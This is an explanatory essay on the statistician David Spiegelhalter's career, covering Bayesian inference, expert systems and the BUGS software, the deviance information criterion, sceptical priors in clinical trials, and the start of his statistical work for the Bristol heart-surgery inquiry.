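# David Spiegelhalter's career, from Bayesian biostatistics to the public understanding of risk

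## Who is David Spiegelhalter, and how was he trained?

Sir David Spiegelhalter (born 1953) is a British statistician and an emeritus professor at the University of Cambridge. He belongs to the Bayesian school of statistics, which assigns a probability to anything unknown and revises it as data arrive. For three decades from 1981 he worked on medical statistics at the Medical Research Council (MRC) Biostatistics Unit in Cambridge, where he helped create BUGS, a program for Bayesian calculation, and advised several public inquiries on statistics. The public knows him better for his later books, broadcasts and research on how to explain risk.

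The second half of Spiegelhalter's career began in October 2007 when, at 54, he took a Cambridge chair in the public understanding of risk. He had written mostly for statisticians and doctors, but began writing for patients, journalists, judges and newspaper readers as well. He also continued his earlier work, keeping a part-time post at the MRC until 2012, and he still publishes on clinical trials.

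### Oxford and University College London

Spiegelhalter went to the state grammar school in Barnstaple, Devon, and read mathematics at Keble College, Oxford, taking his BA in 1974. He told Oliver in *Can taking risks increase your chance of living?*, an interview that followed his BBC documentary of October 2012, that he liked the pure mathematics and "couldn't stand the statistics". His lecturers had taught statistics with "no data whatsoever" and no link to any real problem. Then the pure mathematics "got too tricky", and he encountered Bayesian statistics, which he found "beautiful and sensible". He credited the statistician Adrian Smith with introducing him to it some forty years before the interview, which puts the introduction in his undergraduate years.

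He moved to University College London (UCL) for an MSc in statistics (1975) and a PhD (1978), with Smith as his supervisor. His thesis was called *Adaptive Inference Using Finite Mixture Models*. A finite mixture model describes a population that consists of a few subgroups when nobody has recorded who belongs to which. Take the heights of a crowd of adults, with sex left off the form. If a share w₁ of the crowd are women and w₂ are men, the overall distribution of a height x is

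w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x),

where f₁ and f₂ are the distributions of height among women and among men. Given only the heights, the statistician tries to recover the shares and the two distributions, and can then work out how probable it is that a particular person is a woman: w₁f₁(x) divided by the whole sum. Replace women and men with ill and healthy, and height with a test result, and the same formula gives a diagnosis.

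### Bayesian inference

Suppose that 10 people in every 1,000 have some illness. Before anyone takes a test, a person picked at random has a 1% probability of being ill. This is the *prior*, the belief before seeing the data. Now all 1,000 take a test. It flags 9 of the 10 who are ill and 99 of the 990 who are healthy. Of the 108 people flagged, 9 are ill, so a flagged person has a probability of 9/108, or about 8%, of being ill. This is the *posterior*, the belief after seeing the data.

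Many people expect a much higher figure, because the test is right about 90% of the time in both groups. But healthy people outnumber ill people by 99 to 1, and a tenth of a very large group is still a lot of false alarms. The arithmetic is easiest to carry around as odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds of illness are 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio measures how much more often the test flags an ill person than a healthy one. Here it is 90% divided by 10%, or 9. Multiplying the prior odds by 9 gives 9 to 99, or 1 to 11, which is the same 8% probability as before. If a second test of the same quality also flags the person, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, the old posterior serves as the new prior, and multiplying by 9 again gives odds of 9 to 11, or 45%.

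Any statistician would do the same sum in this example, because the prior is a count of people. Statisticians disagree when there is no such count. Frequentists define a probability as the proportion of times something happens over many repetitions. A new drug's true effect on survival doesn't vary across repetitions, so for them it makes no sense to speak of a 70% probability that the drug works. They attach probabilities to the procedure instead, and ask how often a test of this kind would mislead if people used it repeatedly. A Bayesian is willing to say 70%, meaning a degree of belief given the evidence so far.

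The obvious objection is that degrees of belief differ from person to person. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (Vovk and Shafer, 2023), Dawid, who lectured at UCL throughout Spiegelhalter's time there, described a classroom puzzle that shows both the difficulty and the attraction of the Bayesian approach. A visitor to a strange city sees buses numbered 3, 7 and 21 and wants to know how many buses there are. If every number is equally likely to come past, the sightings favour a total of 21 over a total of 42 by 8 to 1, because each of the three sightings is twice as probable in the smaller fleet. Yet a visitor who can see that the city is large, and who started out thinking 42 twenty times as likely as 21, should still prefer 42, by 20 to 8. Someone with a different first impression will arrive at different odds. Dawid called the calculation "just handle turning" and thought the hard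 part was deciding what to feed into it. A Bayesian has to state that starting opinion openly, so that others can criticise it. Three sightings are too few to bring the two visitors into agreement, but more data usually will.

Dawid also objected to the standard alternative, the hypothesis test of Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. It fixes the rate of false alarms in advance, conventionally at 5%, and then makes the rate of misses as low as possible. Dawid disliked fixing one error and "letting the other look after itself". He pointed to an argument by Dennis Lindley and the American statistician Leonard Savage that a rational person should minimise a weighted sum of the two error rates and fix neither in advance. Lindley was the leading British Bayesian of the time and Dawid's senior colleague at UCL.

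The screening example shows why. If α is the false-alarm rate and β is the miss rate, there will be 990α false alarms and 10β misses among the 1,000 people. If a miss does fifty times as much harm as a false alarm, the total harm is 990α + 500β. The test above, with both rates at 10%, scores 149. A stricter cut-off that lowered false alarms to the conventional 5% but raised misses to 25% would score about 175, so the conventional choice is worse. The weights depend on how common the illness is and how much harm each mistake does, and a fixed 5% reflects neither.

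### What the older generation gave him

Lindley taught Smith, who taught Spiegelhalter. Lindley told Statistics Views that Smith was "the brightest student I've ever had". With Antonio Machì, Smith translated *Theory of Probability* by Bruno de Finetti, the Italian mathematician who argued that probability is a person's degree of belief and does not exist outside the mind. Spiegelhalter still holds that view, and has written an essay titled "Why probability probably doesn't exist".

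Spiegelhalter also had support from statisticians who were not Bayesians, including David Cox and John Nelder. He told Oliver that they and three other "giants" of the previous generation, Lindley, George Barnard and Peter Armitage, were "always extremely encouraging and generous". The Royal Statistical Society's *List of previous winners 2025* (2025) confirms that all five won the Guy Medal in Gold, the society's highest award, and that Smith (2016) and Spiegelhalter himself (2020) later won it too.

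### Posts

Spiegelhalter held two jobs before finishing his doctorate. One took him, already a Bayesian, to Berkeley for a year, where the frequentist Neyman had built up the statistics department. After the PhD he followed Smith, who had become a professor at Nottingham, and worked there as a research assistant for the Royal College of Physicians.

| Dates | Post |
|---|---|
| 1976 | Research assistant, Brunel University |
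| 1977–78 | Visiting lecturer, University of California, Berkeley |
| About 1978–81 | Research assistant for the Royal College of Physicians, at the University of Nottingham |
| 1981 – March 2012 | MRC Biostatistics Unit, Cambridge (two-fifths of his time from 2007) |
| October 2007 – December 2018 | Winton Professor for the Public Understanding of Risk, Cambridge (three-fifths of his time until 2012) |
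| 2016–2023 | Chair, Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication, Cambridge |
| 2017–2018 | President, Royal Statistical Society |
| May 2020 – May 2026 | Non-executive director, UK Statistics Authority |
| From June 2026 | Independent member, Regulation Committee of the UK Statistics Authority |

The dates for the Winton chair and the Winton Centre are those that Spiegelhalter, in *David Spiegelhalter's Personal Home Page*, gives himself.

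### Honours

The Royal Statistical Society gave Spiegelhalter its Guy Medal in Bronze in 1985, in Silver in 1994 and in Gold in 2020. Its *Announcing our honours recipients for 2020* (2020) mentions the two earlier medals in the same sentence as the WinBUGS software and his part in winning acceptance for Bayesian analysis of clinical trials. That work can't fully explain the bronze, because the BUGS project only began in 1989. The gold was for contributions to the "methodology, application and public understanding" of statistics, probability and risk, which covers both halves of his career. The society also counted eleven "read papers" by him, while most statisticians never give one. An author presents a read paper at a meeting of the society for open debate, and the journal prints the criticisms along with the paper.

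The Royal Society elected him a Fellow in 2005. He received an OBE in 2006 for services to medical research and a knighthood in 2014, which the Royal Society describes as for services to medical statistics. On that description, the knighthood was for his earlier work, although he had by then held the risk chair for nearly seven years.

Spiegelhalter won the Royal Society's Michael Faraday Prize, awarded each year to a scientist or engineer for explaining science in lay terms, for his later work. Churchill College (2020), where he is a Fellow, said he won it for bringing insights from statistics and probability "vividly home to the public at large" and to people who make important decisions. The college also noted that he was a prominent voice on the statistics of Covid-19.

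He became one of the first 100 Fellows of the Academy for the Mathematical Sciences, a new British national academy, when it launched on 29 January 2026, according to the Usher Institute's *Founding Fellows of the Academy for the Mathematical Sciences announced* (2026). The University of Cambridge says the academy chose its Fellows for discoveries, for work in education or for applying mathematics across society. Spiegelhalter has a fair claim on all three grounds.

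### Present position

Spiegelhalter is now Emeritus Professor of Statistics. Some reference works still describe him as chair of the Winton Centre, which closed in 2023.

His most substantial public office in recent years was at the UK Statistics Authority, the statutory body that oversees the Office for National Statistics, which produces most of the country's official figures, and the Office for Statistics Regulation, which checks them. He joined its board on 27 May 2020 for three years, and a second term ran to 26 May 2026, according to his board profile on the Authority's website. Adrian Smith had left the board the month before Spiegelhalter joined, according to the membership list in the Authority's *The Board*.

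That term has ended. He attended his last board meeting on 21 May 2026, where the interim chair, Penny Young, praised his expertise and his support for staff in both offices, according to minutes from the UK Statistics Authority (2026). His home page still lists the directorship with no end date.

Spiegelhalter still has a role at the Authority. In April, Young told the board that he would become an independent member of its Regulation Committee on 1 June (UK Statistics Authority, 2026). He had sat on the committee as a director since July 2021. The committee decides whether official statistics comply with the Code of Practice for Statistics and so deserve the label "accredited". The UK Statistics Authority's *Regulation Committee* (2026) states that the staff who produce the statistics do not attend. In April 2026, the committee confirmed accreditation for the results of the 2021 census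 in England and Wales but excluded the figures on gender identity.

He also still publishes in medical statistics. The University of Cambridge lists a 2025 paper on a warning system for maternity units. It also lists a 2026 article in the medical journal *JAMA*, which he wrote with three other statisticians, on the US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance about Bayesian methods in clinical trials.

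## How did his work on expert systems lead to the BUGS software?

BUGS grew out of a dispute in artificial intelligence. In the early 1980s, many researchers were building expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge and use it to reason about a particular case. The usual design had two parts, which Lauritzen (2011) defines in *Expert Systems and Local Computation*: a knowledge base, which holds the knowledge of the field, and an inference engine, the set of algorithms that draws conclusions from it. Researchers mostly accepted this design but disagreed about how the engine should handle uncertain knowledge, which includes nearly all medical knowledge.

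### Certainty factors against probability

In the mid-1970s Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan devised "certainty factors" for MYCIN, an expert system that diagnosed meningitis and blood infections. An expert gave each if–then rule a number between −1 and 1 to show how much the evidence should lower or raise belief in the conclusion. Heckerman (2016), in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, explains the arithmetic with an example. Dr Watson, a practical joker, tells Mr Holmes that his burglar alarm is ringing, and then the more reliable Mrs Gibbons tells him the same. Watson's report has a factor of 0.5 and Mrs Gibbons's has 0.9. Because both rules support the same conclusion, they combine as 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. The rule "if alarm, then burglary" has a factor of 0.99, and factors along a chain multiply, so the factor for a burglary is 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94.

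Then the radio reports an earthquake, which can also set off the alarm. Holmes should now be surer that the alarm rang and less sure that he has had a burglar. But the rule from alarm to burglary passes on any increase in belief, whatever its cause, so the earthquake makes a burglary look more likely. The same flaw leads to double counting. If the radio, the television and a newspaper all report thousands of deaths at Chernobyl, a system using certainty factors counts them as three pieces of evidence even when all three relied on one source.

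The earthquake is easy to handle with probability. Suppose that burglaries and earthquakes each happen on one night in 1,000, independently, and that the alarm rings if either happens and at no other time. When it rings, the probability of a burglary rises from 0.1% to about 50%. When the radio reports an earthquake, the probability falls back to 0.1%, because the earthquake already explains the alarm.

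The designers of expert systems had practical reasons to avoid probability. A full probability table for 30 yes-or-no items has over a billion entries. The usual shortcut assumed that a patient had exactly one of the listed diseases and that, given the disease, the symptoms were independent, which was often false. Certainty factors were meant to avoid those assumptions, but Heckerman proved in 1986 that they amount to likelihood ratios and that combining them usually requires even stronger assumptions of independence. Lunn, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009) recall in *The BUGS project* that a prominent statistician had already called certainty factors "ad hoc quantitative mumbo-jumbo" while discussing a 1984 paper by Spiegelhalter and R. P. Knill-Jones on computer support for clinical decisions.

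### Exact calculation on a graph

The critics still had to show that probabilities could be computed in practice. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist in Los Angeles, was working on this at the same time as Spiegelhalter. He argued for probability on graphs in 1982, and a year later he and Jin Kim published an exact method for tree-shaped networks. *Local Computations with Probabilities on Graphical Structures* (Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter, 1988) extended exact calculation to general networks.

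Their example was a chest clinic with eight yes-or-no items. A visit to Asia can lead to tuberculosis, and smoking can lead to lung cancer or bronchitis. One item records whether the patient has tuberculosis or lung cancer. That item affects the X-ray result, and together with bronchitis it affects breathlessness. Drawing an arrow from each cause to its effects gives a graphical model. The eight items have 256 combinations, so a full probability table needs 255 numbers. The graph needs only 14, because the expert gives the probability of each item only for each combination of its direct causes. Multiplying these local probabilities together recovers the full table.

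The method then avoids ever writing that table out. Pearl restated it in much this form in the printed *Discussion of the Paper by Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter*:

1. Link any two causes that share an effect, and drop the arrowheads. Such causes bear on each other once the effect is known, as the burglar and the earthquake did.
2. Add links until every loop of four or more items has a short cut across it. The clinic needs one extra link, between lung cancer and bronchitis.
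3. Find the cliques, the largest groups in which every item has a link to every other. The clinic has six, with two or three items each, and their tables hold 40 entries in total.
4. Join the cliques into a tree, so that any item that two cliques share also appears in every clique between them.
5. Pass evidence along the tree.

To see the last step, suppose that 5% of patients have tuberculosis or lung cancer, that 4% have lung cancer, and that a positive X-ray raises the 5% to 50%. The X-ray's clique shares only the item "tuberculosis or lung cancer" with its neighbour, and sends it the ratio of new to old probability, which is 50/5 = 10 for "yes" and 50/95 for "no". The neighbour multiplies its entries by those ratios, so lung cancer goes from 4% to 40%. No information is lost, because the X-ray is related to lung cancer only through the shared item. After one round of messages in towards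 a chosen clique and one back out, every clique has the exact probabilities given all the evidence.

Frank Kelly, who opened the *Discussion*, thought the best argument for probability would be a demonstration that it could work. The paper provided one, within limits, because the amount of computation grows exponentially with the size of the largest clique. In the portion of MUNIN (a system for diagnosing nerve and muscle disorders) that the paper used, the largest clique had four items. But Max Henrion pointed to a medical system with almost 600 diseases in which some findings had 150 possible causes. Linking all of those causes would produce a table with 2¹⁵¹ entries. Gregory Cooper had proved that the general problem is NP-hard, so there is almost certainly no efficient exact method that works for every network.

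The idea was also less new than it looked. A geneticist complained that colleagues had been using similar calculations, known as "peeling", on family trees since the 1970s, and Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter apologised for missing that work. Three researchers in Aalborg contributed the tidier tree of cliques in step 4, which the pair adopted in their reply.

### From tables to simulation

Another objection led more directly to BUGS. Peter Cheeseman asked where all the numbers came from. A single item in MUNIN needed 270 probabilities, and he estimated that an expert would have to see about 3,000 cases to justify them. Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter replied that they could treat each set of probabilities as unknown and give it its own node, as an extra parent of the item it governs. They would then use patient records to revise it by Bayes' rule.

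Once a parameter is a node, the graph can describe a regression as well as an expert's knowledge, with one node for the slope and one for each data point. In *Bayesian Analysis in Expert Systems*, Spiegelhalter, Dawid and colleagues (1993) still did exact calculations for individual cases and used a convenient family of priors to learn the probabilities. Most statistical models aren't so convenient. A slope, for example, can take any value, so a finite table can't list every possibility.

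Simulation avoids this problem. Pearl had suggested it for graphs in 1987, and Kelly raised it again at the 1988 meeting. The method fixes the observed nodes, lets the others vary at random according to the model, and records how often each value occurs. Statisticians call such methods Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). These methods draw a long chain of samples, each depending on the last, whose distribution approaches the posterior. Gibbs sampling is the version that redraws one unknown at a time, given the current values of all the others.

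The graph makes each redraw cheap. If V is the set of all nodes, data and unknowns alike, then

p(V) = product over all v in V of p(v | parents of v).

To redraw a node w, hold everything else fixed. Any factor without w in it is now a constant, and can be dropped. That leaves

p(w | everything else) ∝ p(w | parents of w) × product over the children c of w of p(c | parents of c).

This is the *full conditional* distribution of w. The term for w acts as the prior and the terms for its children act as the likelihood, so each step is a small Bayesian inference. A model with thousands of nodes needs this calculation thousands of times, but no single step has to use the whole model.

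### One sweep of a regression

A simple example is a straight line y = α + βx with random scatter around it. The unknowns are the intercept α, the slope β and the precision τ, which is 1 divided by the variance of the scatter. Each data point y has all three as parents. The example has three points, (1, 3), (2, 4) and (3, 8), and priors so vague that they hardly matter. The starting values are β = 2 and τ = 1.

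With the slope fixed at 2, each point gives an estimate of the intercept α, namely y − 2x. These estimates are 1, 0 and 2. The full conditional for α is a normal distribution centred on their average, 1, with variance 1/(3τ) = 1/3. The sampler draws a random value from this distribution, say 1.4.

With α = 1.4 and τ = 1, the full conditional distribution of the slope β is normal with mean Σx(y − 1.4)/Σx² = 26.6/14 = 1.9 and variance 1/(14τ) = 1/14. A draw from this distribution might give β = 2.1.

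The line 1.4 + 2.1x misses the points by −0.5, −1.6 and 0.3, and their squares add up to 2.9. With a vague gamma prior, the precision τ has a gamma distribution with shape 3/2 and rate 2.9/2, so its mean is about 1.03. A draw from this distribution might be 0.8.

That completes one sweep, and the next starts from β = 2.1 and τ = 0.8. After several thousand sweeps, the analyst discards the early ones, which still depend on the starting values. The share of the remaining draws in which β is above zero estimates the posterior probability that the line slopes upwards.

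### Building BUGS

The Medical Research Council funded a programmer, Andrew Thomas, who joined its Biostatistics Unit in 1989 and began writing BUGS. At Nottingham, 80 miles away, Alan Gelfand and Spiegelhalter's former supervisor, Adrian Smith, were doing the work that brought Gibbs sampling into mainstream statistics. Lunn and colleagues say that the two projects were entirely independent and had different starting points. But the groups had already had some contact, as Smith had spoken at the 1988 meeting, where he asked how the graphs would handle probabilities as parameters and priors with several layers.

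Before BUGS, anyone who wanted a Gibbs sampler wrote it from scratch. Gilks, Thomas and Spiegelhalter (1994), in *A Language and Program for Complex Bayesian Modelling*, put the time at anything from a few days to several weeks for a moderately complex model, and several hours more for a change to it. In BUGS the user only describes the graph. The core of the regression takes two lines:

`y[i] ~ dnorm(mu[i], tau)`
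`mu[i] <- alpha + beta * x[i]`

The tilde marks a random quantity and the arrow a calculated one. Adding priors for `alpha`, `beta` and `tau` and a loop over the data points completes the model. The lines can come in almost any order because they describe relationships, not steps to carry out. The expert-system designers had separated knowledge from inference in the same way. BUGS also contained a small expert system, which used the form of each node's full conditional to choose a method for sampling from it.

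This made it possible, in an example from the 1994 paper, to estimate the risk of disease from exposure to industrial chemicals even though nobody had been measured for both. One group of workers had records only of disease and another only of exposure, but everyone's job was known. BUGS treated each missing exposure as one more node to redraw, with a probability that depended on the person's job.

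Thomas and his colleagues showed a prototype at a conference in Valencia in April 1991 and released a first version for Unix in February 1993, on disks, for a voluntary payment of £25. Wally Gilks was lead author of the 1994 paper and edited the textbook *Markov Chain Monte Carlo in Practice* (1996) with Sylvia Richardson and Spiegelhalter. In 1996 the project moved to Imperial College London, where Nicky Best became one of its leading members. The Windows version, WinBUGS, dates from this period and brought the software many more users. David Lunn worked on extensions for modelling drug concentrations in the body and on tools that let users add their own functions. In 2004 Thomas, by then in Helsinki, started an open-source version, OpenBUGS.

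By 2009 WinBUGS had over 30,000 registered users, in fields from fisheries to actuarial science. The project had received about £1.3 million in direct UK funding over two decades. Only Thomas and Lunn understood the program's internal design in detail. Spiegelhalter supplied much of the theory and helped design the software, but the people who wrote it contributed at least as much.

### The deviance information criterion

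When a new model takes a few lines of code, people fit a lot of models and need some way to choose between them. Spiegelhalter (2002), writing with Nicky Best, Bradley Carlin and Angelika van der Linde, proposed the deviance information criterion (DIC). The deviance of a set of parameter values θ is

D(θ) = −2 log p(data | θ),

which is large when the model fits badly. A more complicated model can nearly always reduce it, so DIC adds a penalty:

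DIC = mean deviance + p_D,
p_D = mean deviance − deviance at the posterior mean of θ.

The mean is taken over the posterior, and the model with the lowest score is preferred. The penalty p_D is the "effective number of parameters", which need not be a whole number. For example, if an unknown θ has a prior with variance v and is measured once with variance 1, p_D is v/(1 + v). If the prior is very wide, the data alone determine θ, and it counts as one full parameter. If v = 1, the prior and the data contribute equally, and θ counts as half a parameter. This matters for models with many similar units, such as patients or districts, where a shared prior pulls the estimates together, so a simple count of parameters would exaggerate the model's complexity.

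Lunn and colleagues reported in 2009 that the DIC paper was the third most cited in mathematics over the previous ten years, and Giles (2014) counted more than 4,600 citations on Google Scholar. It was cited so often partly because WinBUGS calculated DIC automatically, so the counts are better evidence that DIC was convenient than that it was sound.

The theory behind DIC has gaps. The value of p_D changes if the analyst rewrites the same model in terms of the logarithm of a parameter, for example, because the average of the logarithms isn't the logarithm of the average. It can also be unreliable when the posterior is far from a normal distribution. Martyn Plummer, who wrote the rival program JAGS, argued in 2008 that the penalty was too light. Mixture models, the subject of Spiegelhalter's own thesis, are especially awkward. *Deviance Information Criteria for Missing Data Models* (Celeux,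 Forbes and colleagues, 2006) showed that DIC has several versions for these models, depending on whether the unrecorded group labels count as parameters.

The Royal Statistical Society reopened the debate at its Newcastle conference in September 2013, where two of the discussants in Moreno, Vázquez-Polo and Robert (2013) said that choosing between complex models "remains an open problem". Spiegelhalter, Best and colleagues responded with *The deviance information criterion* (2014), which compared DIC with its rivals and considered the criticisms and proposed improvements, some of them their own. Five years earlier, Spiegelhalter had agreed with Lunn and colleagues that DIC was a useful tool whose implementation needed improving. DIC is easiest to defend when used for the modest purpose Plummer describes in *Comment on article by Celeux et al*, which is to find an economical description of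 the data rather than to identify the "true" model.

### What went wrong with BUGS

BUGS's own developers have made the most damaging criticisms of it. The language accepts almost any model, sensible or not. For example, the mean of a single yes-or-no outcome fixes its variance, so there is no extra scatter to estimate, but BUGS will still fit a model that includes some. Lunn and colleagues had seen the meaningless results in print. They had also seen bad priors spread from user to user. One popular prior, a gamma distribution with two tiny parameters, is often unsuitable for the variation between groups. It remained in use partly because beginners copied it from the BUGS team's own examples. The manual opened with the warning that "Gibbs sampling can be dangerous!", but the program gave no warning about either mistake.

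Speed was the other weakness. In *Some thoughts on the BUGS package for Bayesian analysis*, a comment on Lunn and colleagues' article, Gelman (2009) thought BUGS was at its best with complicated models of small datasets. It had worked well on an economics experiment with about 100 participants, once he had found a way to stop it crashing. But when he allowed each US state four coefficients of its own in a model of income and voting, BUGS "basically ground to a halt", and he would not have trusted the answer even if he had let it run all night. He and Jennifer Hill rewrote their textbook to rely more on a faster program. He still put "It really works!" first on his list of the good things about BUGS.

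The regression above shows one cause of the slowness. A steeper line through those three points needs a lower intercept, so with the precision held fixed, the slope and intercept have a posterior correlation of −0.93. Gibbs sampling changes one while holding the other still, so it can only take small steps. About 13 sweeps give as much information about the slope as one independent draw. For a straight line, subtracting the average from x removes the correlation. A model with several coefficients for each of 50 states may have no such simple fix.

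### What replaced it

Stan, now one of the main alternatives, addresses that problem directly. BUGS mostly updates one parameter at a time, whereas Stan updates all the parameters together at each step, as Stan's *Transitioning from BUGS* explains. It does this with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of MCMC that uses the slope of the posterior to make long moves. JAGS stayed closer to the original, as Plummer wrote it to be a "BUGS clone" that would run on many kinds of computer. Goudie, Turner and colleagues (2020) kept the BUGS approach in *MultiBUGS* and sped it up by spreading the calculation across several processors.

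WinBUGS, OpenBUGS and MultiBUGS are still free to download, but the University of Cambridge says on the Biostatistics Unit's website that they are "no longer actively developed". It directs users to JAGS, Stan, NIMBLE and Turing, and still offers code from *The BUGS Book* (2012), the textbook Spiegelhalter wrote with Lunn, Christopher Jackson, Best and Thomas.

The BUGS language has lasted better than the programs. JuliaBUGS, which TuringLang describes as a new implementation rather than a wrapper around the old software, can run existing BUGS models with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. An add-on, *rjuliabugs*, available in 2026, lets people do the same from R, a language many statisticians use.

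## What did his statistics do for clinical trials, hospitals and public inquiries?

BUGS made very complicated models practical, but Spiegelhalter's best-known work for doctors and public inquiries mostly rests on much simpler calculations. The hard part was choosing the right comparison. A trial result needs to be compared with the opinion of someone who doubts it, and a hospital's deaths with the number an ordinary hospital would have had.

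### Convincing a sceptic

A randomised trial assigns patients to treatments by chance. When the outcome is death, the result is usually summarised as a hazard ratio, the death rate on the new treatment divided by the rate on the old one. Suppose 200 patients die during a trial and the hazard ratio is 0.70, with a 95% interval of 0.53 to 0.92. By the usual standard, the new treatment works because the interval excludes 1.

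Spiegelhalter, Freedman and Parmar (1994), in *Bayesian Approaches to Randomized Trials*, wanted to know whether such a result would also persuade a doubter. Their sceptical prior is centred on no effect and makes large effects unlikely. They measured its strength in imaginary deaths, as if the sceptic had already seen a trial of that size in which the two treatments came out level. If the prior is worth n₀ deaths and the real trial has m, then on the logarithmic scale

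posterior mean = m × log(observed hazard ratio) / (n₀ + m),
posterior variance = 4 / (n₀ + m).

With a prior worth 200 deaths, the trial gets half the weight. The logarithm of the hazard ratio shrinks from −0.36 to −0.18, which moves the hazard ratio from 0.70 to 0.84. The sceptic now thinks some benefit is 96% probable, but isn't yet convinced by the usual standard because the interval, 0.69 to 1.02, includes 1.

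That prior is very sceptical. The 1994 paper suggested a prior worth about a quarter of the planned trial, and 50 imaginary deaths would give a hazard ratio of 0.75 (0.59 to 0.96), which is convincing because the interval excludes 1. The result stops being convincing at about 130 imaginary deaths, a prior equivalent to being 95% sure before the trial that the hazard ratio lay between 0.71 and 1.41. Readers can decide whether they were more doubtful than that.

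Spiegelhalter and his co-authors reanalysed a published trial of two drugs, levamisole and fluorouracil, given after surgery for bowel cancer. After 192 deaths, the drugs appeared to have cut the death rate by a third. A sceptical prior, given as much weight as evidence from 120 deaths, lowered the estimated cut to 22%, with an interval that still excluded no effect. But the drugs were toxic and inconvenient, and other researchers had suggested that they would be worth using only if they cut the death rate by at least a quarter. Under the sceptical prior, the probability of a cut that large was 35%, and adding the results of an earlier trial lowered that probability to 22%. Spiegelhalter and his colleagues thought the trial might reasonably have continued.

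A sceptical prior also guards against stopping a trial too soon. A committee that looks at the results five times has five chances to be misled by a lucky run. Frequentist designs therefore require stronger evidence at each look. The 1994 paper showed that a sceptical prior given as much weight as 27% of the planned trial's data has much the same effect, keeping the overall false-positive rate at 5%.

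When a treatment seems to be failing, the paper recommends the opposite test, which uses an "enthusiastic" prior centred on the benefit the trial's designers hoped for. In an MRC trial of misonidazole, a drug meant to strengthen radiotherapy, even with this prior the probability that the benefit justified the risk of nerve damage was 1.6%. The MRC had stopped the trial without using Bayesian methods, and this analysis supported its decision.

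### Whose prior?

Because people's degrees of belief differ, whoever chooses the prior can determine the result. Expert opinion is also an unreliable basis for a prior. When nine clinicians gave their expectations for a new radiotherapy schedule, the ranges given by two of them did not overlap. Before seeing any results from a trial of neutron therapy for pelvic cancers, ten specialists slightly favoured neutrons on average, although earlier randomised trials had favoured conventional radiotherapy. The new trial's interim results agreed with the earlier trials.

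Spiegelhalter replied that nobody has to pick one prior. An analyst should report how the data would change each prior in a "community of priors", ranging roughly from the sceptic's to the enthusiast's. In the neutron trial, the specialists' hopeful prior and the pessimistic one from earlier trials both led to a probability below 1% that neutrons offered a worthwhile benefit. When the priors lead to different conclusions, readers can see that the trial hasn't settled the matter. A later review, *Bayesian methods in HTA* (health technology assessment), accepts that some subjectivity is unavoidable and so requires anyone using a prior to state the evidence for it.

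He also pointed out that conventional trials already depend on judgement. Designers choose the number of patients by assuming an effect size, and they can make a trial cheaper by assuming an unrealistically large one.

*Bayesian Approaches to Clinical Trials and Health-Care Evaluation* (2004), by Spiegelhalter, Abrams and Myles, gave these methods a full textbook treatment. The 1994 paper had stopped short of the full programme of Lindley, who wanted to weigh the harm of each possible mistake. It argued that nobody could predict how doctors would respond to a published result, so any figures for the consequences would be speculative. A journal article can reasonably leave readers with a range of opinions, but a regulator has to approve the drug or refuse it.

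### The American drug regulator

In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on Bayesian trials of drugs and biological products. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, said in the FDA announcement that the methods would help with the high costs and long timelines of drug development. The biggest change concerns false positives. *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, by Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek, explains that the agency would no longer insist on controlling the false-positive rate when the prior contains real information. That rate is calculated by assuming that the drug does nothing, which earlier evidence may already contradict. The requirement stays for trials with a non-informative prior.

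Spiegelhalter, Jack Lee, Frank Harrell and Lisa LaVange welcomed the draft in *JAMA*. They argued that Bayesian analysis gives a "direct answer" to whether a drug works, by computing the probability of benefit. Gelman (2026), in *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials*, agreed with most of their article but disliked that question. He wrote that effects vary between patients, and that the size of the average effect matters more than whether it is above zero. Spiegelhalter's own bowel-cancer example supports Gelman. The sceptic thought it 98.5% probable that the drugs reduced deaths, but only 35% probable that they reduced them enough to be worth taking.

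In a third *JAMA* article, Scott Evans, Thomas Fleming, Holly Janes and Lori Dodd were much warier. They feared that Bayesian methods could lose the benefits of randomisation, rely on assumptions that nobody can check, and let a drug company's own prior into the analysis. Gelman thought they were wrong about randomisation, which Bayesian analyses use as much as any other, but he conceded that a bad prior can produce a bad answer.

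The fear about companies is well founded. If a trial with 200 deaths gives a hazard ratio of 0.80, with an interval of 0.61 to 1.06, the result is inconclusive. Adding an optimistic prior centred on 0.70, and carrying as much information as another 200 deaths, changes the estimate to 0.75 (0.62 to 0.91), an apparent success. Gelman and his co-authors would require a clearly stated prior and a way for reviewers to see how much it changed the result. The 1994 paper had gone further, suggesting that sceptical priors might particularly suit regulators.

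### Children's heart surgery at Bristol

Spiegelhalter worked with surgeons at Great Ormond Street Hospital on a "cluster of failures". In *Witness Statement of Professor Sir David Spiegelhalter* (2024), he recalled that this was why he was asked to lead the statistical team at the public inquiry into the deaths of babies after heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary.

The Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry wanted to know how good the available data were, whether Bristol's results differed from those of other centres, and what anyone could safely conclude from flawed records. Its *Statistics Relating to the Clinical Performance of Paediatric Cardiac Surgical Services* lists six main sources. Two were national: Hospital Episode Statistics, which hospital administrators compiled, and a register that surgeons ran. The other four were Bristol's patient administration system, the children's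 clinical records, the surgeons' logbooks and a regional heart register. The team considered none of them wholly reliable.

A fair comparison needs risk adjustment, because some hospitals treat sicker patients. Suppose that nationally 4% of low-risk patients and 20% of high-risk patients die after an operation. A hospital that treats 50 of each should expect 2 + 10 = 12 deaths, and its actual total should be compared with that number. The Bristol team calculated expected deaths this way, using the child's age, the type of operation and the period. They deliberately did not adjust for a child's condition just before surgery where earlier care could have affected it, because if poor care had made babies sicker, the adjustment would have hidden that failure.

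The clearest result was for open-heart surgery on children under one. The administrative data recorded 41 deaths at Bristol from 1991 to 1995, which the team estimated was 24.1 more than a typical centre would have had (95% interval 12 to 34). For open surgery on children of all ages, the estimate was 30 to 35 excess deaths, depending on the method. Splitting the children into two age groups at their first birthday gave 30.1, and also separating out babies under 90 days gave 34.3.

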